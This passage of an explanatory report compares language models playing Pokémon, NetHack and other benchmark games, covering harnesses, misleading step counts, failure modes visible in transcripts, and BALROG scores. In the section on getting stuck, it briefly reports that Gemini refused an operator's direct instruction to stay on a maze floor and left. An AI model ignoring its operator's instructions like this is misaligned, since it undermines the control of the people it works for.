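| Gemini 3 Pro, *Crystal* | Late 2025 | A later version of Zhang's harness | Finished, with hidden opponent | About 24,178 turns, 424.5 hours |
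| Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Late 2025 to February 2026 | Labelled screen, notes | Victory Road | About 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | From early 2026 | Labelled screen, notes | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there |
| Gemini, *Blue*, reduced harness | About March 2026 | Scripts it wrote itself | Finished | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Finished May 2026 | Labelled screen, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | Finished | – |
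| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Announced June 2026 | None, apart from some form of memory | Finished | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed* | By 29 July 2026 | Vision-only harness | Finished | – |

### Why steps and hours mislead

Karten and colleagues warn against ranking the runs by the last column, because the projects variously count "steps", "actions" and "turns" and have no agreed definitions of these terms.

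The change that came with Opus 4.7 shows how large the distortion can be. To run away from a wild creature, a player dismisses a message, moves the cursor to the right command, confirms it and dismisses another message. If escaping takes six presses, the same button presses over 200 encounters use 1,200 steps when the harness accepts one press per step, but only 200 when it accepts the whole sequence at once.

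Longer button sequences can also hide worse play. If Opus 4.6 averaged 1.5 presses per step on its way to Victory Road (the true figure is unknown), its 30,000 steps would contain 45,000 presses. A successor that averaged 3.3 presses per step, as Fable 5 did in qingze's run, could press 99,000 buttons, more than twice as many, and still take 30,000 steps.

Step counts still have some value, because each step is a decision, and a model that can safely commit to five moves at a time is more capable than one that has to check after each. Hershey had earlier limited the number of presses because long sequences led to mistakes, so an older model with the new allowance might only have made mistakes faster. Models also use the same allowance differently. In qingze's harness, Opus 4.8 never queued more than three presses, and a small open model pressed a single button 60% of the time.

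GPT-5's record of 6,470 steps needs careful interpretation, because many of those steps must have contained several button presses or used a tool that walked a whole route. Readers of Bradshaw's comparison pointed to PokeBotBad, a hand-written program that once finished *Red* in 1 hour, 48 minutes and 27 seconds (6,507 seconds), faster than any human at the time. If each of GPT-5's steps had been a single press, it would have needed less than one press for every second of that speedrun, in a game where walking one square takes a fraction of a second.

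Measuring runs in hours avoids this problem but introduces others. The Gemini Team preferred hours because models take different amounts of time over each action. But the livestreams pause the game while the model thinks, so the total depends on how fast the company's servers produce text as well as on how well the model plays. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run averaged about 27 seconds per step, GPT-5.1's *Crystal* run 41 and Gemini 3 Pro's 63. On *Crystal*, Gemini 3 Pro took about 2.6 times as many steps as GPT-5.1 and 3.9 times as many hours. Neither ratio measures skill alone, and the two runs may not have ended at the same point.

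Comparing milestones doesn't solve the problem, because *Red* lets players do many things in different orders. Opus 4.7 tended to leave a dungeon when it ran into difficulty and try something elsewhere, so it could look slow at one milestone and fast at the next. It is safest to compare whether each model finished the game and what help it had, although this is the crudest measure.

### What the models already knew

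Walkthroughs in the training data helped the models progress through the game. The first Gemini run got further than the early Claude runs partly because Gemini had learned that the way out of one city was behind a small tree on the city's eastern side. Later Claude models had learned this too, along with the rough locations of many dungeon exits and important items.

Qingze's prompt told Fable 5, in capitals, not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. Yet just after choosing its first creature, the model wrote down which one its rival was about to take and that a battle would follow. Much later, it recognised an ordinary opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. It was playing in Chinese, but its notes and reasoning used the English names of places, including "Viridian" 304 times. Qingze concludes that a prompt can't remove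 knowledge that already shapes how the model interprets a picture.

Qingze ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Crystal*, which the model seemed to remember much less clearly. In 763 turns, over three starts from the beginning, it never crossed the first stretch of countryside. In *FireRed* it had visited two towns and completed the parcel errand by turn 278. The difference may partly reflect weaker recall, but it comes from one short experiment that ended when the money ran out, and the games differ in other ways. For example, the stretch in *Crystal* has one-way ledges that make it awkward to cross. Other models have finished *Crystal* with the help of maps.

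Knowing the walkthrough can't be enough, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read it too and still won only three badges. The guides give the order of events and the location of important items, but models seem to remember very little about how to solve individual puzzles, which took most of the steps. Between 2025 and 2026, models mainly got better at seeing the screen, keeping useful notes and dropping plans that weren't working. Finishing *Red* or *FireRed* therefore shows that a model can carry out a long plan whose outline it already knows, but not that it could have worked out the plan in an unfamiliar world. To test that, qingze proposes altering the game's map so that a memorised route would lead the player astray.

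Developers could also have deliberately trained a model on Pokémon, given the publicity. There is no evidence that Anthropic did, and Claude's slow progress over more than a year makes it less likely. Qingze found no evidence that would distinguish the effects of deliberate training from those of the large amount of Pokémon writing online.

### One run at a time

Chance affects these runs more than the milestone charts suggest. Claude's time in an early cave varied widely between attempts, depending on where it happened to wander. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed.

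Opus 4.7 had good luck of this kind. Earlier models sometimes used a move called Dig, which takes the player out of a cave. In Victory Road, this can also reset the boulder puzzles and undo hours of work. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of the Pokémon on its full team could learn the move, and the model later threw the item away to make room. Some viewers thought this removed one of the main dangers of the cave. Others thought Dig would only have delayed Opus 4.7, because its notes were good enough by then to solve the same puzzles again.

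Repeated runs would settle such questions. In April 2025 Bradshaw estimated that a proper comparison needed at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test. Time is now less of an obstacle, since ten consecutive runs of *Crystal* at GPT-5.1's pace would take about 45 days. Money and the way the streams are organised are still problems. Each developer has had free access to only one company's models, and none has put all three companies' models through full playthroughs on the same harness.

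## What the Pokémon transcripts show about getting stuck

A single run is poor evidence about which model plays better, but it leaves a long written record. Viewers of the Claude stream can read the model's reasoning beside each screenshot and compare its notes with the game. A few people who have done this for months report that the long delays usually came from more than one problem at once. The model might misread the screen, hold a belief that kept it from using what it saw, lose track of what it had learned, or search badly.

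Records like these help show why a model gets stuck. If it writes that an object is irrelevant and then walks past it, we have some idea of what went wrong. The records are much less useful for judging how often each failure happens, because viewers remember the absurd episodes and nobody has counted the ordinary ones. They also can't separate the causes, since each new Claude model changed in several ways at once, and sometimes the harness changed too. And as qingze cautions, a model's written reasoning is a description of itself, not a direct view of what happens inside the network. When viewers say that a model "believed" something, they mean at most that its text and actions fitted that belief.

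### The switches in Victory Road

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way forward. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, which Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote, reports that Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Later puzzles had too many tiles for this to work well, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game, so on this account the problem was mostly poor vision.

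A viewer who commented on the essay disagreed, recalling that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch tile looked different from the others and wrote down guesses about what it was. It often guessed that the tile was an item, which it tended to ignore, and at other times it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration". It sometimes wrote that it should identify the right tile before pushing anything, but then turned its attention to a ladder or went back to bumping into walls in case they hid invisible doors. The viewer considered this mainly a failure of reasoning, because anyone looking for somewhere to put a boulder should try the one odd-looking tile first, even if, like children playing in the 1990s, they don't know in advance what a switch looks like.

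The viewer's account is probably the better guide to Opus 4.6. It is more detailed, and although the viewer was working from memory, so was the essay's main author, who admits to not having followed that model's run closely. Vision still plays some role in the viewer's account. Opus 4.6 had trouble ruling that guess out because it had not learned what an item looks like, as a child would have by this stage of the game.

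Two other episodes count against the eyesight explanation. Opus 4.7 had one switch's position in its notes and in saved screenshots, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. This looks like the knowing-doing gap, in which a model has the right fact but doesn't act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a text map of the cave that gave the type of each tile it had explored. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model solved two of the four boulder puzzles on its own but made such slow progress on the others that Zhang added the boulder strategist.

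The models' vision was very poor in early 2025. *Research Notes* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 heading straight for the bed or a plant in the opening bedroom, confidently mistaking it for the stairs. They typically wandered for another 50 to 70 actions before stepping on the stairs more or less by accident. The models kept trying to walk through impassable tiles even when these were marked in red. Vision had improved enormously by June 2026, when Anthropic announced Fable 5's *FireRed* run, but better vision alone wouldn't have prevented many of the delays.

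### The Card Key in Silph Co.

Silph Co. is an eleven-floor office building with many locked doors. The Card Key that opens them lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot and looks like any other item. Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps to get through the building.

Unlike the other Claude models, Opus 4.5 had become convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It spent weeks rechecking the floors of a building too large for it to keep track of where it had been. It usually failed to notice the key, even though the harness put a small text label on items and characters. When it did notice the key, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. Then, on one trip, it picked the key up for no obvious reason. Poor vision clearly contributed, but a model with poor vision has more reason to inspect anything it can't identify, unless it believes that items are worthless.

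Other moments in the same run make it easier to tell failures of attention from failures of eyesight. Opus 4.5 walked past a tree it had to cut down to enter a gym while it was looking for an open path, then noticed the tree a few minutes later on the way back, once it had stopped looking for a path. In the Team Rocket Hideout, it was searching for an elevator that it knew was to the right, but the only way forward was over two spinning tiles to the left. It stood at that spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the tiles fewer than five times. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator. It lost about 9,000 steps this way. The view was much the same on each visit, so an inability to see the tiles can't explain why the model noticed them only sometimes.

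Some false beliefs came from other games. In *Red* and *Blue*, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the *FireRed* remake, the guard wants tea, an item that the original games don't have. Gemini spent many hours in *Blue* looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard. Opus 4.7 made a smaller mistake of this kind when it walked past a healing station, taking it for a shop because it had a blue roof, as shops do in later Pokémon games. The Gemini Team thinks that the second run's prompt to play as a newcomer prevented several of these errors, but may also have stopped the model from using what it correctly remembered.

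Other mistakes began as a misreading of the screen and then persisted. OpenAI's o3 misread the three balls containing the starting creatures as being two tiles to the left of their actual position. It repeated this error for hundreds of actions, wandering around a narrow part of the laboratory where there were plainly no balls. The anonymous tester attributes this to o3 being better than the other models at remembering its context, including its own mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar errors but was more likely to write that its earlier claims were obvious nonsense.

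The Gemini Team calls a severe form of this "context poisoning". The model writes a false statement about the game into its goals and summaries, then reads it again each time it decides what to do. At one point Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move. Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch errors like this, but sometimes introduced them.

### Notes in the Cinnabar Mansion

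The Cinnabar Mansion contains the key to the seventh gym. Its switches open some barriers and close others, so a note that a corridor is blocked is useful only if it also records how the switches were set. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out how the switches affected the barriers, and it kept writing its mistakes into its notes. It spent 112,000 steps there, nearly half of its run. It eventually found the key, but the essay's author thought this looked like luck.

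Memory and reasoning are hard to separate here. The model needed an accurate record of what had happened after each press to understand the switches, but it had to understand them to write accurate notes, so a mistake in either its notes or its understanding made the other worse.

Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road was more clearly one of memory. The commenting viewer recalled that the model had once written down what a switch looked like, and that the note helped with later puzzles. Opus 4.6 then deleted the note while cleaning up its files.

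Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also deleted notes it needed. Engadget reports that it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint in Mt. Moon, an early cave, and woke up at a nearby healing station. It wrongly believed that it had got through the cave, so it deleted all its notes about the cave. The deletion made sense given that belief, but Opus 4.6 was still working on the puzzles described in the note it deleted.

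*Research Notes* offers a possible explanation for such poor judgement about notes. A model has no real sense of how long a task has taken, so it often fails to record the solution to a puzzle that held it up for days. For the same reason, it might underestimate how useful an existing note is.

### Digging out and giving up

A model that has run out of things to try in a cave can easily escape with the move Dig, but it loses the progress it made inside. By April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had entered Mt. Moon, got stuck and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times. Later Claude models did much the same in Victory Road. This was especially wasteful because, with their weak memory, they often took a long time to solve the boulder puzzles again.

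Gemini, like Claude, sometimes let its whole team faint to escape from an area. The Gemini Team also describes what it calls "agent panic". When its Pokémon were low on health or nearly out of moves, the model repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or escape. Its reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and for whole stretches it stopped using its pathfinder. The repeated writing may not have caused the worse play, because health tends to run low deep inside confusing dungeons, where the model might have played badly anyway.

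Gemini also struggled when the goal looked close but the route first led away from it. On one floor of the Rocket Hideout, the stairs it needed were to the south, but it could only reach them by a long detour. Zhang told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that Gemini refused and left the floor.

The pathfinder, another copy of the same model, received the whole problem at once and could solve this maze in a single attempt, though the Gemini Team notes that this worked only if the context wasn't too long. The model could evidently find the route, even though it failed to while playing turn by turn. This comparison is about as close as the transcripts come to isolating a cause, but the two copies had different prompts as well as different contexts, and either could have made the difference.

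Unlike the models that stayed stuck for weeks, Opus 4.7 often left puzzles it could have solved. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it went to fetch a move that lights up caves. The trip didn't help, because the harness already marked the walkable tiles there. It also wasted steps going back and forth between dungeons it could solve.

Leaving isn't always a mistake, though. Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps walking around the top of the gym with the tree in front of it, and even tried to cut through the roof. It eventually gave up and did other things. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately. Opus 4.7 likewise got stuck in Silph Co. because it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and didn't know where to use the Card Key. It left and worked out the problem after it came back.

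A break may help because it gives a bad idea time to drop out of the model's context. That would help when a false belief is the obstacle, but not when the puzzle needs more attempts. The model can't easily distinguish these cases, and according to the essay, noticing that you are stuck is probably harder than people instinctively think.

Persistence could also lead to a new idea. On a sloping road in *Blue*, Gemini landed on one of two tiles that it couldn't walk off because the harness entered button presses too slowly. It spent four hours trying to escape with ordinary movement, an escape item and Dig. Then it thought of using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited, and escaped. Players don't normally use Fly this way, and the trap doesn't exist in the ordinary game, so the model is very unlikely to have remembered the solution from a walkthrough.

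### What improved between models

Note-taking shows the clearest improvement. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the files that two Claude models had written after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had recorded what characters said without picking out what mattered, and two of its files contained nearly the same information about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files, organised into folders. One file listed lessons from the model's own failures, such as trying every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles because each could lead somewhere different.

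Anthropic chose these examples from one run of each model, but viewers noticed a similar change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took plenty of notes but seldom seemed to read them, while Opus 4.5 could usually find its way back to a place if it had written down the route.

The newer models were also better at noticing when they were repeating themselves. Opus 4.5 got through the early forest and Mt. Moon without the days of wandering that had delayed its predecessors, and Opus 4.7 seemed even quicker to try something else. But no one has measured this, and it is hard to judge by watching. The essay's author, for instance, thought Opus 4.7 might actually be a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

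Opus 4.7 also learned to avoid the game's trainers, opponents who start a battle when the player walks in front of them. Opus 4.5 had treated these battles as if they happened at random.

Planning improved too. Opus 4.5 paid little attention to anything beyond its immediate goal. Before its rematch with the last opponent, Opus 4.7 bought items that revive fainted Pokémon, and it remembered to use one in the deciding battle. That was new for Claude, though Gemini had prepared for a rematch in 2025, when it lost to the second gym leader and then spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that were strong against hers.

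Spatial reasoning improved less. Opus 4.7 still walked into objects to see if they were solid. It could see the trees that a player can cut down but didn't always realise what they were. Even the much stronger Fable 5 had trouble finding its way around an unfamiliar game.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested this by giving Fable 5 a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, too recently for the model to have learned much about it from walkthroughs. The harness and the 2,000-turn limit were the same as in the *FireRed* run.

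| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | About 2.5 to 3 hours | About 40 to 60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screen images | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |
| Text written by the model | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |

In the fan-made game, Fable 5 wrote much more and made about a third as much progress, but updated its notes almost exactly as often. The counts of "blocked" and of repeated dialogue come from the model's own text, so they only roughly measure how often it hit a wall or spoke to the same character again. The fan-made game also had a harder opening maze, so unfamiliarity may account for only part of the difference.

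In a more direct example of what went wrong, Fable 5 stood in front of a healing station at turn 456, described it correctly, and walked on. At turn 1,570 it took on an errand involving someone at that station and wrote down where the person was. It then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, almost seven hours after first seeing the station, it was still guessing which staircase might lead there.

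Fable 5 could recognise the building and understand the errand, but it hadn't kept track of how the places connected. It tried to do so by inventing a written notation for a map, with entrances, lanes and the directions in which floor tiles carried the player. Qingze thinks the hard part is turning images into a map, and doubts whether written notes can represent an entire island.

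## BALROG and other standard test suites

The evidence that Fable 5 struggled with the fan-made game comes from a single run, and most livestream evidence also comes from single runs. Standard test suites have each model play many times and give every model the same tasks, observations and allowed actions. But they usually provide a much plainer harness than a livestream does, so a low score is weak evidence about what a model could do with better tools.

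BALROG is especially useful for comparing language-model agents with specialised players because Paglieri and colleagues built it from games that researchers already used to train RL agents. Its six environments differ greatly in length and difficulty.

| Environment | What the player does | Typical length in turns | Games per task | Score for one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows an instruction on a grid, such as going to a blue ball and then picking up a grey key | 10 | 25 | 0 or 100 |
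| TextWorld | Finds a treasure, a coin or a recipe's ingredients in a house described in words | 100 | 20 | Share of the task completed |
| Baba Is AI | Pushes word blocks around to change the rules of a puzzle | 100 | 5 | 0 or 100 |
| MiniHack | Crosses mazes, fights in corridors or pushes boulders, using NetHack's rules | 100 | 5 | 0 or 100 |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and stays alive | 1,000 | 10 | Share of 22 achievements |
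| NetHack | Plays the full game | 10,000 to 100,000 | 5 | Progression score, from 0 to 100 |

The software generates each game from a random seed, a number that determines the level. A model is therefore unlikely to see the same level twice and can't succeed by remembering a solution. BabyAI has five kinds of task and Baba Is AI has 40 puzzles, so each provides well over a hundred games per model if all the planned runs take place. NetHack, the longest and most variable game, provides only five, so its score is the least reliable.

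### What 16 observations leave out

All the environments use the same 16-observation history, but it covers much more of some tasks than others. A ten-turn BabyAI task fits inside it. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, the player searches up to 40 rooms for a coin at least 20 steps from the start. Even if the player walked straight to the coin, the first few rooms would have dropped out of its history on arrival.

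GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, found the coin in one of 20 attempts. Paglieri and colleagues attributed the failures to poor exploration, since models returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others entirely. They suggested that an efficient player would search systematically and keep track of where it had been. But the standard harness gave the model nowhere to keep such a record beyond the recent history it could still see, so the harness must account for some of the failure.

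The history is even more limited in NetHack, where the harness keeps old game messages and descriptions of the surroundings but shows the character's health and possessions only for the current turn. The researchers did this to keep the text from getting too long. They also considered showing models a full human game before play began, but a single NetHack demonstration could take more than 700,000 tokens, which made the experiment too expensive in 2024.

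### How a NetHack game becomes a percentage

In 2024, every model would have scored zero on NetHack if only wins counted, and the game's own points are a poor guide to progress. Paglieri and colleagues therefore built a new measure from recorded human games.

For each dungeon level *d*, they took the human games that reached that level and worked out what fraction ended in victory. This gives an estimate of *P*(win | *d*), the probability that a person who has got that far will win. They did the same for each experience level *x*, which rises as a character kills monsters and becomes stronger. If *d* and *x* are the highest levels an agent reaches, then:

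progression score = 100 × max[*P*(win | *d*), *P*(win | *x*)]

The starting position, level 1 on both scales, counts as 0, and victory counts as 100.

BartekCupial's *NetHack Progression Metric* gives the example of a character that reaches dungeon level 15, worth 30%, and experience level 12, worth 33%. Its score is the larger number, 33%. If the character had reached dungeon level 15 without getting much stronger, it would still have scored 30%, even if it died on the next turn, because only the highest levels reached count.

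The probability comes from human players, who have usually collected good equipment before they reach a given depth. An agent that runs down every staircase gets the same credit even though it may be a few turns from death, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that the agent has a 30% chance of winning.

Early levels add very little to a NetHack score. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game in the first round of tests, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. It averaged 0.48% over five games, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.48. The two numbers can be equal only if the model scored above zero in exactly one game, so its score in that game must have been about 5 × 0.48, or 2.4%.

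### The 2024 results

The overall BALROG score is the plain average of the six environments. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 32.64%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 32.34%, a difference well within the uncertainty. These are their scores when they played from text alone:

| Environment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 68.00% | 77.60% |
| TextWorld | 42.06% | 39.31% |
| Baba Is AI | 37.50% | 33.66% |
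| MiniHack | 15.00% | 10.00% |
| Crafter | 32.73% | 33.10% |
| NetHack | 0.58% | 0.37% |
| Average | 32.64% | 32.34% |

Both models followed simple instructions on a grid fairly well, but they often failed when they had to put one object next to another. In Crafter they unlocked about seven of the 22 achievements. They could collect wood and fight, but they didn't learn to build a shelter against the creatures that come out at night. The best agents trained on Crafter earn about two thirds of the possible reward, which is a slightly different measure.

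No model solved any of MiniHack's boulder puzzles, in which one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. None finished any of the game's quests either. The quests require players to use items they find, such as a wand that freezes a river of lava so they can walk across.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, had the best NetHack average, at 1.57%. The researchers tested it only on NetHack because it was expensive to run. Its score was nearly three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they took as a sign that extended reasoning helped. But the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged 19.32% across BALROG, scored 1.16% in NetHack, twice Sonnet's score. With only five games per model, it is hard to draw conclusions from differences this small, but every model was stuck near the beginning of the game.

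The Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's service flagged the harmless game text as unsafe and blocked it. Without TextWorld, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have averaged 25.2% instead of 21.0%.

### Playing with images

The researchers also ran every environment except TextWorld with a single image of the current screen added to the text description. With the image, GPT-4o's average fell from 32.34% to 22.56%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.64% to 35.48% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 21.00% to 25.76%.

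These averages aren't quite comparable, since the text average includes TextWorld and the image average doesn't. The comparison below uses the same five environments for both.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |

Gemini's apparent improvement came almost entirely from dropping the game it had been unable to play. GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the three smaller models in the test really did get worse. Only Claude clearly benefited. Paglieri and colleagues suggested that its training to operate a computer through screenshots had helped.

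They also tested whether the models were simply unused to Crafter's flat, blocky pictures by redrawing the game with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which are all over the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 37.27% to 25.45%, and most of the other models did slightly worse too, so the unfamiliar graphics evidently weren't the only problem.

Models of that period still did badly when they played from text, which removed much of the visual difficulty. Trouble interpreting images can explain much of the early Pokémon record, but not a score below 2% in a version of NetHack that came with a written description and a map made of characters.

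### Knowing what to do and not doing it

The models did have basic information about NetHack. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described such food as very dangerous when asked separately. Paglieri and colleagues called this the knowing-doing gap and studied it with a short questionnaire. They asked seven models about the consequences of eating rotten food, overeating, climbing the stairs on the first level (which leaves the dungeon and ends the game), making a monster invisible and praying to an angry god. They then checked whether the same models avoided these mistakes in play.

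All seven recognised, at least in part, that eating rotten food was a bad idea. Five of them ate it anyway.

The gap between what models know and how they play is real, but it doesn't explain every foolish death, and the stairs are a less clear case of it. Six of the seven models left the dungeon by the first staircase, which ended the game at once. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had answered correctly about this in the questionnaire, so they knew the rule and broke it. The other four had not drawn the right conclusion there and may simply not have known the rule.

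GPT-4o may have known that rotten food is dangerous but failed to recognise when food was rotten. A model that is asked whether rotten food is dangerous doesn't have to work out that the food is rotten. During play, NetHack doesn't label a corpse with its age, so the player has to remember when the monster died. If that happened more than 16 observations ago, the model can no longer see it.

A better memory would help with that failure, but not with a model that recognises the danger and eats the corpse anyway. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these two failures. Overeating is better evidence of a failure to act on knowledge, because models died of it even when the prompt included advice against it. Some later researchers have tried to close this gap between knowledge and action by training models on games the models had played themselves.

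### BALROG scores in 2026

Paglieri and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that ranks entries by their average across the environments. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 58.1%. Less than two years earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 32.64%. The leaderboard accepts new models in the standard harness and new ways of prompting existing models, which may include a longer history. A higher score can therefore reflect a better model, a better harness or both.

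The average is also a poor guide to NetHack. Each environment contributes one sixth of it, so a model could score 83.3% overall by playing the other five perfectly and scoring zero in NetHack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's NetHack result of 0.58% added only 0.1 points to its average. Without NetHack, its average would have been 39.1%.

By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's average of 58.1% means a total of 348.6 points across six environments. The model averaged 69.7% on the other five environments if none of those points came from NetHack, and 65.7% if 20 of them did. The overall average therefore doesn't show whether the model is stuck at the start of NetHack or well into the game. Improving from 68% to 100% on BabyAI, whose tasks take about ten turns, raises the average by more than improving from 0% to 30% on NetHack.

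The best NetHack game released for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, reached 20.61%, a point from which about one in five people go on to win. The best game in 2024 reached only 2.4%. Because the 20.61% comes from one selected game, it should not be compared with an average over five games.

GPT-6 Astra has also won a full game of NetHack, under very different conditions. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that it completed version 3.6.7 on a public server on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny found no earlier win by a language-model agent. The model won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters.

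Astra wrote its own harness for these games, which let it send several commands at once, use small programs for tedious jobs, keep notes in files and look things up in the game's source code. BALROG's standard harness gives a model none of these abilities. Kenny, who had spent part of the year trying to design a perfect harness by hand, didn't read the code Astra wrote.

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the wins by bots and by Astra as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and characters suitable for beginners. Their company was presenting its own system for beating the game, so they had a reason to draw the contrast. Still, although one win in three attempts with a strong character shows that a general model can finish NetHack, it leaves open how reliably it can do so.

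Part of the remaining difference may come from the NetHack Learning Environment, the standard research version of the game, which BALROG uses. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that the environment's restrictions on what an agent can see and do put much of the game's complexity out of reach. Those limits would hold back trained networks as well as language models. Kenny's agent, by contrast, played through an ordinary terminal, as a person would.

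### Separating sight from planning

Other suites are designed to show which ability a model lacks. *lmgame-Bench*, released in 2025, tested 13 models on games including the platformer Super Mario Bros, the puzzle games Sokoban, 2048, Candy Crush and Tetris, and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney. Its harness has separate modules for perception and memory, which researchers can switch on or off. The perception module turns the picture into text, for example by listing what is in each square of a puzzle. If a model does badly with the picture but well with the list, its main difficulty was in seeing. If it does badly with both, researchers have to look for another cause.

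Unlike the Pokémon livestreams, the suite also checks for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material in training. This matters most for Ace Attorney, because fans have posted transcripts of its script online. The researchers measured how closely each model could reproduce the script, then changed names and reworded passages so that reciting it would help less.

They then compared the scores with results on other tests. Each game drew on a different mix of abilities. Sokoban scores, for example, tended to correlate with scores in mathematics and programming, while Ace Attorney scores were more closely related to scores on language tests. A model's rank in one game therefore poorly predicts its rank in another, and "being good at games" probably isn't a single ability. However, these correlations are only suggestive because they come from just 13 models.

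VideoGameBench, also from 2025, gives models only raw screenshots and a short description of the controls and goals, and has them play popular 1990s games in real time. The researchers kept three of the games secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 0.48% of the suite. In an easier version, which paused the game while waiting for the model's next action, the best result was 1.6%.

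Slow reactions clearly hurt the models, but removing the time pressure brought them little closer to finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48%, but it completed *Pokémon Blue* with Joel Zhang's harness that same spring, so the score doesn't show what the model could do with help. The score also predates the first time a model finished *FireRed* from screenshots.

### A complete memory, and unfamiliar games

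If BALROG's short history causes the wandering, a model that can see everything it has done should wander less. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) allows a partial test of this, using 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A person may need more than 30 hours and several hundred exact commands to finish one. The models have no outside tools, but the harness keeps the full record of the game in their context for up to 500 steps. The researchers run each game with and without the official hints and measure progress by the essential stages completed.

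Models still lost track of the game when they had a complete record of it. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that as the text grew longer, models believed they had picked up objects that they had not, or walked in circles. In one game, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down again, although they only needed to reverse the directions they had just followed, which were still in the record. Nothing was hard to see or missing from memory, so the models must have had trouble turning a list of moves into a map. Fable 5 had the same trouble with its notes in the fan-made Pokémon game a year later.

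Infocom's games are famous and their solutions are easy to find, so a model may have read them in training. GVGAI-LLM (2025), which Julian Togelius helped to create, uses a simple language for describing arcade games. Researchers can use it to write new games and levels quickly, so a model can't rely on having read about them. The suite draws each scene with a small set of text characters, and measures whether a model wins and how many of its moves accomplish anything. The 2025 models kept making mistakes about where things were and what a move would do. Prompts that spelled out positions helped somewhat, but the models were still far from solving the games.

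More recent results on puzzle games are much better. In August 2026 the company Quesma (2026) repeated its test on *Baba Is You*, the commercial game behind BALROG's Baba Is AI. Grok, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek had improved greatly, even where the version number had hardly changed, while the Chinese models GLM and Qwen had improved more gradually. Quesma looked for signs that solutions to this popular game had leaked into the training data and found none, although it had found such signs in a well-known programming test.

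ARC-AGI-3 goes further by dropping the instructions. The player gets small games it has never seen, and discovering the rules and the goal is part of the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

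Astra did this by writing each game's rules as logical statements in a shorthand it made up. The GVGAI-LLM results from a year earlier are therefore not a reliable description of current models. However, ARC-AGI-3's levels are much shorter than NetHack or Pokémon, so they test how quickly a model understands a new game more than how long it can keep going.

### Winning once and getting better

Slay the Spire requires players to plan as they build a deck of cards and climb a tower, and one defeat ends the run. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) describes SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. A few months before the benchmark's release, leading models could barely win. They now win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. A single percentage for the game would be as misleading as BALROG's average, because results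 depend so heavily on the difficulty setting.

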